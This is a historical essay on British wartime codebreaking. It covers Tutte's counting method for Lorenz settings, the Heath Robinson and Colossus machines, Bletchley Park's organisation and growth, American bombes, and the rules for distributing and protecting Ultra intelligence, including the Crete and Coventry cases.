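To read a message, the codebreakers still needed the pattern of cams on each wheel and each wheel's starting position. They called finding the patterns "wheel-breaking" and finding the starting positions "setting". On each link, the Germans changed the chi wheel patterns once a month until the summer of 1944, though they changed the motor wheel patterns daily. They were supposed to use new starting positions for every message.

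For most of 1942 the operators revealed the starting positions in the twelve letters they sent before each message. Wheel-breaking was harder, and in July Turing invented a pencil-and-paper method for doing it from a depth. It relied on differencing, or adding each character in a stream to the one after it. The result has a 0 wherever a signal stays the same and a 1 wherever it changes. When the psi wheels stand still, their differences are all 0, so the differenced key stream at that point is the same as the differenced chi stream.

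The codebreaker guessed a point where the psi wheels had stood still, with an even chance of being right. The guess gave him one signal for each chi wheel, which he could copy along the sheet every 41, 31, 29, 26 or 23 places, depending on the wheel. With 500 characters of key stream, one guess filled in about 85 places. Further guesses filled in more, but a wrong one eventually put a 0 and a 1 in the same place, and he had to erase it. Copeland says the Testery, a new section under Major Ralph Tester, used this and other hand methods to read nearly every message from July to October 1942.

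In October the Germans replaced the twelve letters with a number that referred to a printed book of settings. The Testery could still recognise a depth, because both messages carried the same number, and could sometimes work out the wheel patterns from the depth. But the number did not help it set the other messages, and depths were becoming scarce as German operators grew more careful.

### Finding the chi settings by counting

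In November 1942, Tutte found a way to work out the wheels' starting positions for a single message if the wheel patterns were known. The five chi wheels had 41 × 31 × 29 × 26 × 23, or about 22 million, possible starting positions. His method tested the first two wheels on their own, which left only 41 × 31 = 1,271 combinations to try.

Let Z be the cipher text, P the plain text, and χ and ψ the streams from the chi and psi wheels. A Δ marks a differenced stream, and the numbers 1 and 2 mark the first and second signals of each character. Then:

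ΔZ₁ + ΔZ₂ + Δχ₁ + Δχ₂ = (Δψ₁ + Δψ₂) + (ΔP₁ + ΔP₂)

The codebreaker could calculate the left-hand side for any guess at the two chi settings. If the guess was right, the result equalled the right-hand side, which contained more zeros than ones because both of its parts did.

The excess in the psi part came from the pauses. *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015), a report written by members of the codebreaking team in 1945, explains that the Germans had tried to prevent it. They arranged the cams so that each psi wheel changed its signal more often than not when it moved, which made up for the zeros produced when it stood still. This balanced each wheel separately but not the sum of two wheels, because all the psi wheels stood still together.

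Suppose the psi wheels move at 70 per cent of characters. To change its signal half the time overall, a wheel must change it on 0.5/0.7, or about 71 per cent, of its moves. The sum of two differenced wheels is 0 whenever they stand still, which is 30 per cent of the time. It is also 0 when they move and either both change or neither does, which adds 0.7 × (0.71² + 0.29²), or 41 per cent. The total is 71 per cent, close to the 70 per cent that Tutte calculated.

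The plain text also produced an excess of zeros, partly because operators doubled the shift characters in case one got lost. They typed a full stop as two figure shifts, an M, two letter shifts and a space. All five differences between consecutive characters in that sequence give 0 when the first two signals of each are added. Tutte found that German military messages gave about 60 per cent zeros overall.

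The right-hand side is 0 when its two parts are both 0 or both 1, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Tutte expected up to 55 per cent in favourable cases, compared with about 50 per cent for a wrong setting.

A small difference like this is easier to detect in a long message. With 2,000 characters, a wrong setting gives about 1,000 zeros, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × ½ × ½), or about 22. The right setting, at 55 per cent, gives about 1,100, which is about 4.5 standard deviations higher. The best of the 1,270 wrong settings typically reaches about 1,070, and the chance that any of them reaches 1,100 is about 1 in 200. With 1,000 characters, the gap shrinks to 3.2 standard deviations, and on average one wrong setting scores as well as the right one. Good and colleagues give about 1,000 letters as the minimum for reliable chi setting. Similar counts then gave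 the settings of the other three chi wheels.

The difficulty was the amount of counting. Testing 1,271 settings against 2,000 characters takes about 2.5 million comparisons. A clerk who made one every second, eight hours a day, would need nearly three months to set two wheels for one message. Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician in the Research Section, estimated that a long message would take perhaps several hundred years by hand, which must include far more than this first count.

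### Heath Robinson and Colossus

Newman suggested doing the counting with electronic circuits like those Cambridge physicists had used to count subatomic particles. In December 1942 Bletchley put him in charge of developing the machines, and his section became known as the Newmanry. *General Report on Tunny* (Michie and Good, 2001) says the first machine arrived in April 1943, while Copeland says it started work in June. The staff named it Heath Robinson, after a cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated machines.

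The machine read two loops of punched paper tape side by side, one with the message and one with the chi patterns. One loop was a character longer than the other, so each pass tested the next alignment. At 2,000 characters a second, the count in the example would take about 21 minutes if nothing went wrong.

The tapes often slipped out of step at speed, which made the count worthless. Errors on the message tape did similar damage, since a single missing letter put everything after it against the wrong part of the chi stream. After three months the section was setting only two or three messages a week. Michie and Good report a general belief that bad tapes were largely to blame, because the staff had not yet realised how much checking the tapes needed. Later the staff made every tape twice, independently, and compared the copies.

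Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office's research station in north London, eliminated the need to keep two tapes in step. Before the war he had designed equipment with more than 3,000 electronic valves, glass tubes later replaced by transistors. His machine, Colossus, used about 1,600 valves and generated the chi stream electronically, so it needed only the message tape. The tape's sprocket holes now set the timing of the circuits, so the rest of the machine kept pace if the tape ran a little fast or slow. Colossus could therefore read 5,000 characters a second, which cuts the time in the example to about eight and a half minutes. Operators could change what it counted with switches and plugs, to apply it to other wheels and new methods.

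Some senior people doubted that the design would work, and Flowers paid for part of it himself. The first Colossus was running at his laboratory in December 1943 and did its first real job at Bletchley in February 1944. Bletchley ordered four more in March and raised the order to twelve in April. The second, an improved model with 2,400 valves, began work in June, so Bletchley had only one Colossus that spring, when the planners of the Normandy landings were using Lorenz decrypts. Ten were in use by the end of the war.

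By then the machines were also doing most of the wheel-breaking. Tutte had successfully tried his counting method on a 15,000-letter message with unknown wheel patterns. Each combination of positions on the first two chi wheels recurred every 1,271 characters, so the message gave about twelve readings of each combination, enough to work out the patterns. Good and colleagues put the minimum message length at about 4,000 letters.

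The Germans made two changes that would have crippled the hand methods. In December 1943 they began using an attachment on links in western Europe that made the movement of the psi wheels depend partly on the message itself. Two different messages sent from the same starting position then no longer had the same key stream, so a depth was useless. But the chi wheels still moved regularly, and the counting method needed only one message. The attachment also caused the Germans so much trouble that they stopped using it from September 1944. The second change came on 1 August 1944, when they began changing every wheel pattern on every link daily, which left too little time to work out the patterns by hand.

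### What people still did by hand

The Newmanry usually used Colossus to find only the chi settings, then removed the chi stream from the cipher text. The Testery separated the plain text from the remaining psi stream by hand. A codebreaker might try the word *dringend* ("urgent") near the beginning. If the guess was right, adding the word to the text left a piece of psi stream, recognisable by repeated letters, as in GGZZZWDD, where the psi wheels had stood still. The codebreakers compared that piece with the known wheel patterns to find the psi and motor settings. They could then type the original cipher text into a British-built copy of the Lorenz machine to get the German message.

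As more machines became available, the Newmanry took over some of this work too. In the last week of March 1945, according to Michie and Good, it found the chi settings of 358 messages and the motor and psi settings of 151, and broke 23 new sets of wheel patterns. Even then, the machines completed the settings for only about 42 messages for every 100 they began. In April the Newmanry had 325 staff, including 273 Wrens (members of the Women's Royal Naval Service). The Testery had 118 staff at the end of the war.

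Hinsley put the usual delay at five to seven days, which fits one message whose dates are known. On 25 April 1943 Field Marshal von Weichs sent the German Army High Command an assessment of the Soviet forces around Kursk. Copeland reports that on 30 April the British sent Stalin a summary that disguised its source. Interception, decryption, translation and drafting all took place within those five days, before the Heath Robinson machine was producing results.

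Other messages took much longer. The roughly 600 staff at the intercept station at Knockholt in Kent had to turn the recorded signals into accurate tape, and at times Bletchley asked for more than they could handle. If nobody had broken a day's wheel patterns within a month, the Newmanry moved the tapes from its working shelves into storage. Bletchley therefore read some of the traffic weeks late or not at all.

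Bletchley also had to choose which teleprinter cipher to attack. The German air force used a different machine, called Sturgeon by the British, that mixed the five signals more thoroughly. Enigma decrypts already provided plenty of intelligence about the air force and navy but little about the army, so Bletchley concentrated on Lorenz. Tutte recalled that the codebreakers found out how Sturgeon worked but could not think of a way to use that to read its messages.

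## Turning breaks into a daily supply of intelligence

Finding a key was one step in a longer process. The codebreakers first needed accurate copies of the messages, sorted by network. Once they had the key, other people had to type out the day's messages, repair the garbled German, translate it and work out what it meant. By 1944 GC&CS was doing this for dozens of keys a day. It had built most of the organisation during the war, usually because an earlier arrangement was failing.

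### From radio signal to report

Suppose a German air force unit sends a message in Red, the main air force key, in the spring of 1943. An operator at a British listening station takes down the Morse by hand and notes the frequency, the time and the call signs of the two stations. The transcript must be accurate because one missed letter can make a correct crib fail.

The listening stations belonged to the Y Service, which several ministries ran jointly. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) puts its strength at about 10,000 people, who were not employed by GC&CS. Beaumanor, one of the largest stations, had 196 radio sets and about 1,300 operators. *The History of Hut 6*, the section's internal history, records 200 sets in use around the end of 1941 and 600 in the summer of 1944. Networks and keys still had to be prioritised, partly according to what the intelligence staff in Hut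 3 wanted to know. Another internal history, The National Archives' *Operational History of Hut 3 Intelligence Guidance to Cryptography and Interception*, covers the reasons for these priorities in each major campaign.

The station sends the message to Bletchley by teleprinter or motorcycle. There the Registration Room sorts it by key and enters it on a form called the Blist, short for "Bannister's List". Late in the war, 3,000 to 4,000 messages arrived each day, according to *Procedure Used in Machine Decoding*, a report by an American bombe unit.

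For a long time, sorting was fairly easy because each message carried a discriminant, a group of three unenciphered letters that told the receiving operator which key to use. During the second half of 1943, the German army and then the air force dropped discriminants from all their traffic. The sorters then had to identify the key from the call signs, the frequency and the pattern of who was signalling to whom, which was the work of traffic analysts. The codebreakers could waste a crib on a message sorted under the wrong key. In November 1943 GC&CS brought the traffic analysts together in a section called Sixta, from "Hut Six" and "traffic analysis".

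In Hut 6, the staff on duty, called the Watch, looked for a crib. They could use a routine report, or a message that the Germans had also sent in a key already broken, which gave them the exact text. These repeated messages were so useful that Hut 6 set up a regular search for them, called "kissing". William Friedman, the US Army's leading codebreaker, toured Bletchley in May 1943. In Arlington Hall Station's *Preliminary Report of Trip to England* (1943), he wrote that weather decrypts were perhaps more valuable as cribs than for the weather.

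The Watch turned the crib into a menu, and the Machine Room sent it to a bombe. Most of the bombes stood at outstations. Smith (2014), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*, lists these as Wavendon, Adstock and Gayhurst, near Bletchley, and Stanmore and Eastcote, on the edge of London. Wrens connected the cables, ran the machine and reported its stops. A surviving time sheet for 29 April 1945 covers an Eastcote bay called Russia, where machines named Rostov, Orel, Kharkov and Stalingrad worked on keys called Jaguar, Avocet, Daffodil and Wasp. The sheet gives the minute each job arrived and finished.

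When a stop proved correct, typists in the Decoding Room set up Typex machines, British cipher machines altered to work like Enigmas, and typed in the cipher text. If German came out, they decrypted the rest of the day's messages and passed the results to Hut 3. In the early years, staff pushed the decrypts on a tray through a wooden tunnel between the huts. In February 1943 both sections moved into a brick building, Block D, and a conveyor belt replaced the tunnel.

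Few decrypts arrived in clean German, because poor reception left gaps and German operators made mistakes and used abbreviations. Hut 3 first worked out the missing or wrong letters, a step called emendation, and then translated the result. Officers from its air and military sections decided whether each message mattered and added what they knew from earlier messages.

Bletchley Park needed card indexes to turn decrypts into intelligence. The air index held hundreds of thousands of cards covering every person, unit, place and piece of equipment mentioned in the decrypts. About two dozen women ran it, and GC&CS kept photographs of the cards under the Bodleian Library in Oxford in case of bombing. If a decrypt contained only an officer's name and a request for spare parts, the cards might show which unit he served with, where it had last been and what aircraft it flew. Analysts could then tell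 from the request that the unit had moved.

Hut 3 had strict rules for separating the German text from its own guesses. If a town's name was garbled but looked like Dreux, the officer had to write "slight indications", "fair indications" or "strong indications" of Dreux. Anything else he added followed the word "Comment". He then gave the report a priority, from one Z to five, and sent it to the ministries and commands that needed it.

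### The naval route

Naval messages went from Hut 8 to Hut 4, the naval section, which translated them and kept its own records. Hut 4 sent full translations by teleprinter to the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre (OIC). The Admiralty wanted the complete text and did its own interpretation because it was an operational headquarters and could give orders to ships during a battle. The War Office and the Air Ministry generally left battle orders to commanders abroad, so Hut 3 had to write reports that a headquarters in the field could use directly.

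Hut 4 also helped Hut 8 find keys. It broke a simpler hand cipher that German dockyards used, and the Germans sometimes sent the same message in that cipher and in Enigma. Hut 8 could then use the dockyard version as a crib. If Hut 4 had only translated decrypts, Hut 8 would have lost some of its best material. Friedman saw the same exchange on the army and air force side, and British staff told him that separating codebreaking from intelligence would make both worse.

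### Growth and cost

Most of the figures in this table come from staff returns and machine records that Smith collected. The WAAF was the Women's Auxiliary Air Force.

| Date | All GC&CS staff | Wrens | WAAFs | British-built bombes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1940 | 674 | – | – | – |
| March 1942 | 1,584 | 159 | 162 | 12 |
| December 1942 | 3,116 | 613 | 400 | 49 |
| December 1943 | 6,864 | 1,874 | – | 107 |
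| Winter 1944–45 | 8,955 | 2,546 | 1,553 | about 200 |

The counts of bombes are approximate. Asa Briggs, a historian who worked at Bletchley, remembered 16 at the end of 1941 and 99 two years later. Wrens and WAAFs made up a fifth of the staff in March 1942, a third that December and nearly half in the last winter of the war. Most of the staff were women, and those who were not Wrens or WAAFs were civilians or in the army.

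Hut 6's output grew even faster than its staff. *The History of Hut 6* notes 79 breaks in one month of 1941, 241 in a month by the middle of 1942, 412 in a month of 1943 and 945 in a month of 1944. A break normally means one network's settings for one day, so the last figure is about 31 keys a day. Information grew more slowly than breaks, because from the beginning of 1942 the German air force gave separate keys to more and more of its formations, and Hut 6 had to find more keys to read the same amount of traffic. The number of message parts the stations intercepted rose much less, from about 64,000 a month in the first half of 1942 to 156,000 in the autumn of 1944.

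The bombe figures show how much came from better organisation. From May 1943 to December 1944, the number of standard bombes in *The History of Hut 6* roughly doubled, from 62 to 131, while their monthly runs rose from about 61,000 to 204,000. Each machine was therefore doing about 60 per cent more runs. (Smith quotes only 9,193 runs for the whole of 1943, from Hut 8's history, so the two sections must have counted different things.)

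Part of the improvement came from reducing the time machines stood idle. In 1943 Hut 6 began asking the outstations for a daily record of every job. At first a bombe that had finished a job usually waited about 20 to 30 minutes before the operators cleared it. By late 1944 the average was under ten minutes. Hut 6 thought better communications were largely responsible, but it also credited the records, which kept people aware of the delays.

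Nobody knows what GC&CS cost. Ministries paid the people they lent, and the government hid much of the other spending. In 1941, for example, £18,429 for Post Office technicians appeared in an appendix to the Post Office's accounts as "free services rendered". Smith found records of nearly £12 million in spending for the whole war, including £6.6 million in Foreign Office salaries and almost £3 million for equipment from the British Tabulating Machine Company (BTM), which built the bombes. This is a minimum for all of GC&CS's work, not only Enigma, because it leaves out the Y Service and most of the pay of armed services staff.

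The British Tabulating Machine Company charged about £7,500 for a bombe, compared with £9,000 for a Spitfire and £7.4 million for one of the navy's newest battleships. However, each bombe also needed about ten people to keep it running day and night.

### Machines ordered in a crisis

Smith argues that GC&CS turned to machines only when its existing methods were failing, and that it never had a long-term plan. It had been recruiting a few mathematicians since at least the early 1930s but had mechanised little. Its first subsection for German naval traffic, set up in May 1938, consisted of an officer and a clerk, and neither was a codebreaker.

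Work on the British bombe, which had a budget of £100,000, started in October 1939, and the first machine arrived the following spring. Hut 8's internal history describes "long and bitter battles" over whether to build the machines in quantity. Turing and Welchman designed them, but Edward Travis, the deputy head of GC&CS, who came from the navy, and Frank Birch, a historian, won those battles. Birch wanted the machines because he thought the navy could not do without the decrypts. Smith uses the two men's role to argue against Jon Agar, a historian of government who believes scientific and technical specialists drove mechanisation.

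GC&CS had given little thought to where it would house the bombes. Hut 11A opened in February 1942 to hold more of them, but within a month GC&CS was planning for up to 49 further machines and 640 staff, far more than the new building could hold.

The U-boats' fourth rotor, which also arrived that February, led to the worst dispute. The physicist Charles Wynn-Williams was designing an attachment, called Cobra, that would let existing bombes deal with it. Harold Keen, BTM's chief bombe engineer, was designing a new machine. GC&CS chose to build 34 Cobras and only six of Keen's machines because it expected Cobra to be ready sooner. By October the Cobra prototype had failed, mainly because of mechanical trouble with the fast rotor. In December Hut 8 broke Shark with the old bombes, which gave GC&CS more time, and Welchman decided to back Keen.

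Tommy Flowers of the Post Office had designed an electronic sensor for Cobra but had no working machine to test it on. In May 1943 GC&CS lent him one of Keen's machines, which broke down and needed a month of repairs. Welchman blamed Flowers's team for not oiling a gear, while Flowers said the machine was badly designed. Nigel de Grey, the second-in-command, finally allowed the tests to continue on condition that Flowers's engineers did not touch BTM's machines. In August Welchman wrote that the arguments for electronic valves had proved "very weak indeed", but four months later Flowers had Colossus running on them.

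All this is good evidence that GC&CS improvised, but weaker evidence that it was slow because its senior staff disliked machines. Before the Poles shared their work in July 1939, the British did not know how the military Enigma's rotors were wired, so they could not have built a bombe to imitate them. BTM's capacity also limited production. The company had other urgent government orders, and in November 1940 it warned GC&CS that it would deliver late unless GC&CS cut its orders for bombes or for other equipment.

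### The letter to Churchill and the changes of 1942

In August 1940 Birch told Travis that Turing was sure he could keep breaking naval Enigma with ten bombes. A year later there were still only six, and Hut 6 and Hut 8 had to share them without a proper system for dividing the time. If Hut 8 suddenly needed machines for a naval key, it could disrupt Hut 6's work on army and air force keys.

Bletchley also had too few people to do the routine work. In October 1941 Turing, Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry wrote directly to Churchill, bypassing Alastair Denniston, the head of GC&CS, and his superior, Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service. Among other complaints, they said they needed more women for the clerical and machine work. Churchill ordered his staff to give them what they needed with extreme priority.

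GC&CS did grow faster afterwards, adding about 170 people a month over the rest of 1942, compared with about 60 a month between December 1940 and March 1942. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because GC&CS also changed its leadership in February 1942 and was getting more bombes, which needed operators. Denniston had also overseen rapid, though insufficient, growth. Keith Jeffery, the official historian of the Secret Intelligence Service, nevertheless connects the letter directly with Denniston's removal.

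Denniston went to London to run the diplomatic and commercial work, and Travis took over at Bletchley. Travis replaced several heads of section, including Turing, whose ideas had been essential to Hut 8 but who was a poor manager.

Hut 3, which turned army and air force decrypts into intelligence, had a separate leadership crisis. Its head, a naval officer named Malcolm Saunders, fought over control of the section's work with Robert Humphreys and a Captain Curtis, who represented the Air Ministry and the War Office. Humphreys knew German very well but wanted his own way, and Curtis knew no German. Early in 1942 the Air Ministry sent Eric Jones, a former textile businessman with no background in codebreaking, to find out what was wrong. Travis first put a committee in charge. When that failed, he removed all three men and, in July, made Jones the sole head, a post Jones held until the end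 of the war.

Bombe sharing also improved in 1942, when a committee began to allocate machine time. Christopher Grey, who studies organisations, thinks the committee worked partly because many of its members had been friends before the war. By May 1943, Hut 8 was getting 2,681 of the 7,012 jobs on the standard machines, or 38 per cent. By then there was sometimes a shortage of jobs rather than machines. *The History of Hut 6* records that machines stood idle at one point because the priorities for the invasion of France had left too few jobs to run.

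### The American share

The United States had factories and money but less experience with Enigma and few stations that could hear German traffic. GC&CS sent John Tiltman to Washington in 1942 to explain its methods, and the US Navy decided to build its own bombes for the four-rotor Enigma. The Navy originally planned to build more than 300 but cut the order to 96 after discussions with Turing and other British experts.

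The National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, had prototype four-rotor bombes by 1 May 1943 and was making two machines a week by the autumn, much faster than BTM could. At the end of the year, 75 of the Allies' 95 four-rotor bombes were American, and the company eventually built about 125. Wilcox notes that members of the US Navy's women's service, the Waves, operated them. When the British machines were busy, GC&CS could send a job across the Atlantic and have the result within an hour.

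Agreements with the US Navy in October 1942 and the US Army in May 1943 broadly left GC&CS in charge of German ciphers and gave the Americans the lead on Japanese ones. Alexander, who had taken over Hut 8, thought this sensible because the British had already solved the main problems of Enigma, and the US Navy would have wasted its best codebreakers on it when there was so much to do on Japanese ciphers. The US Army sent people to Hut 6, and one of its units ran bombes at Eastcote as part of the British system.

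The American machines mostly worked on naval keys, but they probably helped Hut 6 too by freeing British bombes for army and air force work. In December 1944, only 260 of the 20,887 jobs on the standard British bombes were for Hut 8. Smith finds it inconceivable that the British could have done as well without American help. That seems right for naval Enigma from the summer of 1943, but American help cannot explain the earlier successes, because Hut 6 had been reading Red since 1940 and Hut 8 broke into Shark before any American bombe existed.

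### Common room or factory

Historians of the organisation have mostly rejected the popular story that gives most of the credit to a few eccentric academics. Agar describes the GC&CS of 1944 as an industrial bureaucracy, with finely divided labour and machines wherever work piled up. R. A. Ratcliff calls it an intelligence production line and attributes its success partly to having everything under one organisation. In his 2021 article, Smith compares it to the Manhattan Project, though on a much smaller scale.

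Grey argues that GC&CS's codebreakers and translators kept the informal habits of a university, while its machine and communications rooms worked like a factory. This account fits the evidence best. Managers decided that operating communications equipment was so dull that they had to "institute factory methods". Yet in 1943 British staff openly told Friedman that they had no formal organisation and no detailed charts of responsibilities. He found that the most experienced and able person ran each section, whatever their rank or sex.

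In his report for Arlington Hall Station, Friedman rated American codebreakers as at least equal to the British in pure codebreaking. He was impressed by how the British collected scraps of information and coordinated thousands of people. He was an enthusiastic guest, and he believed that Enigma decrypts had largely won the Battle of Britain, which Hinsley denies. But Friedman knew how to run a codebreaking organisation, and he had spent weeks watching Bletchley's work, except for its naval work, which the US Navy had asked the British not to show him.

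Bletchley Park could not produce intelligence daily until a few people had invented the methods, but contrary to the popular story, the work did not then become routine. The section that ran Colossus began in April 1943 with one codebreaker, two engineers and 16 Wrens, who operated the machines. By the spring of 1945, according to Michie and Good, it had 26 codebreakers and 28 engineers, while the number of Wrens had grown about seventeenfold, more slowly than the number of codebreakers.

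Hut 6 also needed experts because the Germans kept changing their equipment and procedures. In 1944 it had to deal with a reflector that German operators could rewire and a device that altered the plugboard connections, and later with enciphered call signs. In July 1944, when Hut 6's output was near its peak, Welchman warned Travis that their machines had "only just been adequate" and that small German improvements might still defeat them.

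## Delivering intelligence and protecting the source

Commanders who acted on a decrypt risked showing the Germans that someone was reading their ciphers. American wartime regulations released by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, stated that such intelligence had no value unless commanders used it, but that a momentary tactical advantage was seldom worth the risk of losing the source.

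A general who attacked because of a decrypt got the benefit on his own front, but if the Germans then changed their ciphers, commanders on every other front would suffer too. Generals left to decide for themselves would probably have taken too many risks, so the authorities in London controlled who received Ultra and what they could do with it.

### How the OIC worked

The Admiralty had learned from a failure in the previous war. On the night after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, its codebreakers in Room 40 read signals that revealed the German fleet's route home. According to Beesly and colleagues, Room 40 had no authority to pass this to the British commander at sea. The operations staff, who had that authority, failed to see what the signals meant and did not send them on.

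Norman Denning, a naval officer, began planning the Operational Intelligence Centre (OIC) in 1937. The same staff combined Bletchley's translations with bearings on German transmitters, sighting reports and air photographs, and could signal their conclusions directly to ships and to Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted submarines.

Rodger Winn, a lawyer by profession, ran the OIC's submarine tracking room. He believed he could estimate where each U-boat was and predict what it would do next. Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), a blog post based on Beesly's book about the OIC, describes how he proved it. He concluded from one signal that a U-boat was going home and might meet two tankers on the way. The Admiralty diverted one tanker, which arrived safely, and left the other on its original course, where it was sunk.

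Decrypts made this work easier but did not replace it. They often came 24 to 48 hours late, and in that time a U-boat could travel 320 to 740 nautical miles. The Germans gave positions as lettered and numbered squares on a chart. From November 1941 they disguised the squares with a simple substitution, so that AB1234 might become CD5678, and they changed the substitution frequently. Beesly recalls that the OIC often needed days to solve a new one, and until then a decrypted position could mean several different places.

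Winn kept plotting U-boat positions during the ten months of 1942 when Bletchley could not read Shark. He used signals from a U-boat's escort vessels, which used another key, to learn that it had sailed, and then estimated its movements. When the decrypts resumed in December, they showed that he had the right areas for most of the 160 or so boats in the North Atlantic.

The US Navy had no such centre when it entered the war. The OIC detected U-boats heading for the American east coast and warned Washington, but Beesly says the Americans made little use of the warning because they had nobody to do the OIC's job.

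Even the OIC could not ensure that an admiral would believe its assessments. In July 1942 Denning correctly judged that the battleship *Tirpitz* had not left its Norwegian anchorage to attack PQ 17, a convoy bound for Russia. Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, disagreed and ordered the convoy to scatter. German aircraft and submarines then sank most of the merchant ships. Beesly calls such cases rare.

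### Special Liaison Units

Armies and air forces abroad needed a different system, because their headquarters moved and Bletchley could usually reach them only by radio. Winterbotham, of the Secret Intelligence Service, proposed the Special Liaison Units after Bletchley broke its first air force messages in April 1940. Two served in France that year, and by the end of the war there were about forty.

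Each unit consisted of a few officers and sergeants, whose ranks Winterbotham kept low to avoid attracting attention. Hut 3 sent them its reports in a British cipher. Every message had to contain the word "Ultra", but American regulations in the NSA's records required senders to put the word inside the text and encipher it with the rest, so that an eavesdropper could not pick out Ultra messages by their headings. The unit deciphered each report, and an officer took it to the commander, waited while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it.

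In March 1944 General Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, directed that an American officer trained at Bletchley join the intelligence staff at each American headquarters in Europe that received Ultra. This officer, called a representative, explained the messages, combined them with other intelligence and advised the commander on how to use them safely. There were about 28 representatives, according to a postwar US Army study held by the NSA. Only two were regular officers, and lawyers were by far the largest group among the others.

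The representative worked in a guarded tent or trailer, with maps on boards that folded shut and locked. The Special Liaison Unit usually brought him messages four times a day, but during operations it delivered the most urgent ones, marked with four or five Zs, as soon as they arrived. He signed for each one and later destroyed it or handed it back. Most representatives also kept notes on German units and airfields. They used perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the entries but could not know in advance which ones they would need. British headquarters had their ordinary intelligence staff handle Ultra instead of a specialist.

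### Who was allowed to know

Churchill thought that far too many people saw the Enigma material. On 16 October 1940 he wrote to General Ismay, the head of his defence office, that he was "astounded at the vast congregation", and he named the Air Ministry as the worst offender. According to Gilbert's *Churchill and Intelligence* (2010), officials had fixed the number of recipients at thirty-one within three weeks. In September 1941 Churchill complained again that a summary about German fuel ships had gone to subordinate headquarters in the Western Desert. He pointed out that the commanders-in-chief could give orders without giving reasons.

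In the early years the British also disguised decrypts as reports from a secret agent. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* describes the imaginary agent, code-named Boniface, as working in German command offices. If the Germans heard about him, they would probably look for a traitor rather than change their ciphers. But an officer who thought he was reading a spy's report had less reason to trust it than if he had known it contained a German commander's own words.

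By 1943 the British had detailed regulations, which the US War Department (1943) accepted in an agreement with GC&CS. In the field, they normally restricted Ultra to the officer commanding an army or air force, his personal representative, and his senior intelligence and operations officers. Corps and division commanders received orders but no explanation. Recipients had to stay away from places where the enemy might capture them. They also had to burn each message as soon as they had acted on it, and only the commander-in-chief's headquarters could keep records. Some American representatives kept card indexes, so either a later version relaxed the rule on records or they ignored it.

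### Cover for an attack

Suppose a decrypt shows that a tanker will leave Naples for Tunis at six the next morning. Under the 1943 regulations, the local air commander had to send a reconnaissance aircraft before he could send bombers. The aircraft could confirm the target and, if the tanker's crew saw it, give the Germans an explanation for the attack. The commander's orders could not name the ship or repeat the exact time and place in the decrypt. He could tell his pilots only what they needed to know and what reconnaissance might have discovered, because the Germans might capture and question them.

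A prisoner's statement or a bearing on a radio transmission could also serve as the second source. Units could use intelligence from simpler field ciphers more freely, but still had to disguise where it came from.

British planners broke the rule in March 1943. Decrypts showed that four merchant ships and a tanker were about to sail for Tunisia in two convoys, with cargoes that Field Marshal Kesselring considered decisive for the campaign. British forces sank the tanker and two of the merchant ships, but Gilbert says the planners had not arranged enough sightings beforehand. On 14 March Bletchley decrypted a message showing that the German air force suspected a security breach. Churchill wanted Enigma intelligence withheld unless commanders used it "only on great occasions or when thoroughly camouflaged".

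The Germans discussed their suspicions in ciphers that Bletchley was reading, so the British could sometimes see when their cover had failed and tighten the rules for handling the intelligence before the Germans found the real cause. A country protecting most other kinds of secret would not get that warning.

### What secrecy cost

The need for a second source was most awkward for a commander on the defensive. In May 1941 Bernard Freyberg, the New Zealand general defending Crete, received the contents of decrypts about a planned parachute landing at Maleme airfield. Gilbert says the Secret Intelligence Service told him not to act on them unless he had another source for the same information. He had none, so he could not concentrate his defences at Maleme, and the Germans took the island. Historians dispute whether this rule or Freyberg's own reading of the decrypts did more harm, but it is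 hard to see what second source he could have found before the landing began.

Secrecy also delayed messages. Special Liaison Units at army headquarters had to use one-time pads, printed sheets of random key that each end used once and then destroyed. The US Army study reports that a unit with Typex cipher machines could handle at least three times as much traffic with the same number of people. The machines also made it easier to repair errors caused by bad reception. The rule requiring pads dated from North Africa, where the Germans might have overrun an army headquarters and captured a machine. It stayed in force in north-west Europe, where the danger had largely passed, so the headquarters that were closest to the fighting and most needed speed had the slower system.

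Some air and army headquarters shared a single Special Liaison Unit even though they were many miles apart. Representatives then lost hours driving to collect and return the messages and received only one delivery a day. According to the study, this may have prevented some intelligence from being used at all.

The rules also separated Ultra from other intelligence. A report that combined the two could go only to the few people cleared for Ultra, so ordinary intelligence summaries left out some of the best evidence. A staff officer without clearance could therefore confidently give his general advice that the general knew was wrong but could not explain why. The US Army study concluded that treating Ultra as a separate profession held back intelligence work as a whole.

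### Coventry

The best-known story about the harm caused by secrecy is that Churchill allowed the Germans to bomb Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940 to hide the fact that Britain was reading Enigma. In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), Winterbotham claimed that decrypts had given clear warning and that Churchill decided against special countermeasures because they might have alerted the Germans. Winterbotham wrote from memory, without access to official records.

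The story is true only if Churchill knew the target early enough to do something useful and chose not to. Other insiders contradict this. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, said that to his knowledge it did not happen. Peter Calvocoressi, who worked in Hut 3, said Ultra never mentioned Coventry and Churchill expected a raid on London. Ralph Bennett, also of Hut 3, thought the decrypts had pointed to somewhere in the Midlands but that Churchill learned the city's name too late. Hinsley believed the codebreakers had narrowed the target to Coventry or Birmingham.

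These accounts differ on how much Bletchley knew, so they do not settle what warning was available. But only Winterbotham's, the weakest evidence of the five, describes Churchill making the choice that the story depends on. Freyberg's case is a better example of secrecy possibly leading to deaths.

### What the German army found

The Germans had good evidence from the start of the war that Enigma was insecure. When they conquered Poland in 1939, they captured papers containing decrypts of their own messages. They also found that the Polish cipher bureau had paid two mathematics students from Poznań unusually large salaries. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a study released by the NSA, reports that army and high command experts questioned captured Poles, who said that Enigma had been broken but could not explain how.

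The German experts decided that enciphering the message key twice was a weakness, so they changed the procedure in 1940, although they doubted that the Poles could have built the machinery to exploit it. They also searched French files, learned that British experts had come to help with naval Enigma and had failed, and then dropped the matter.

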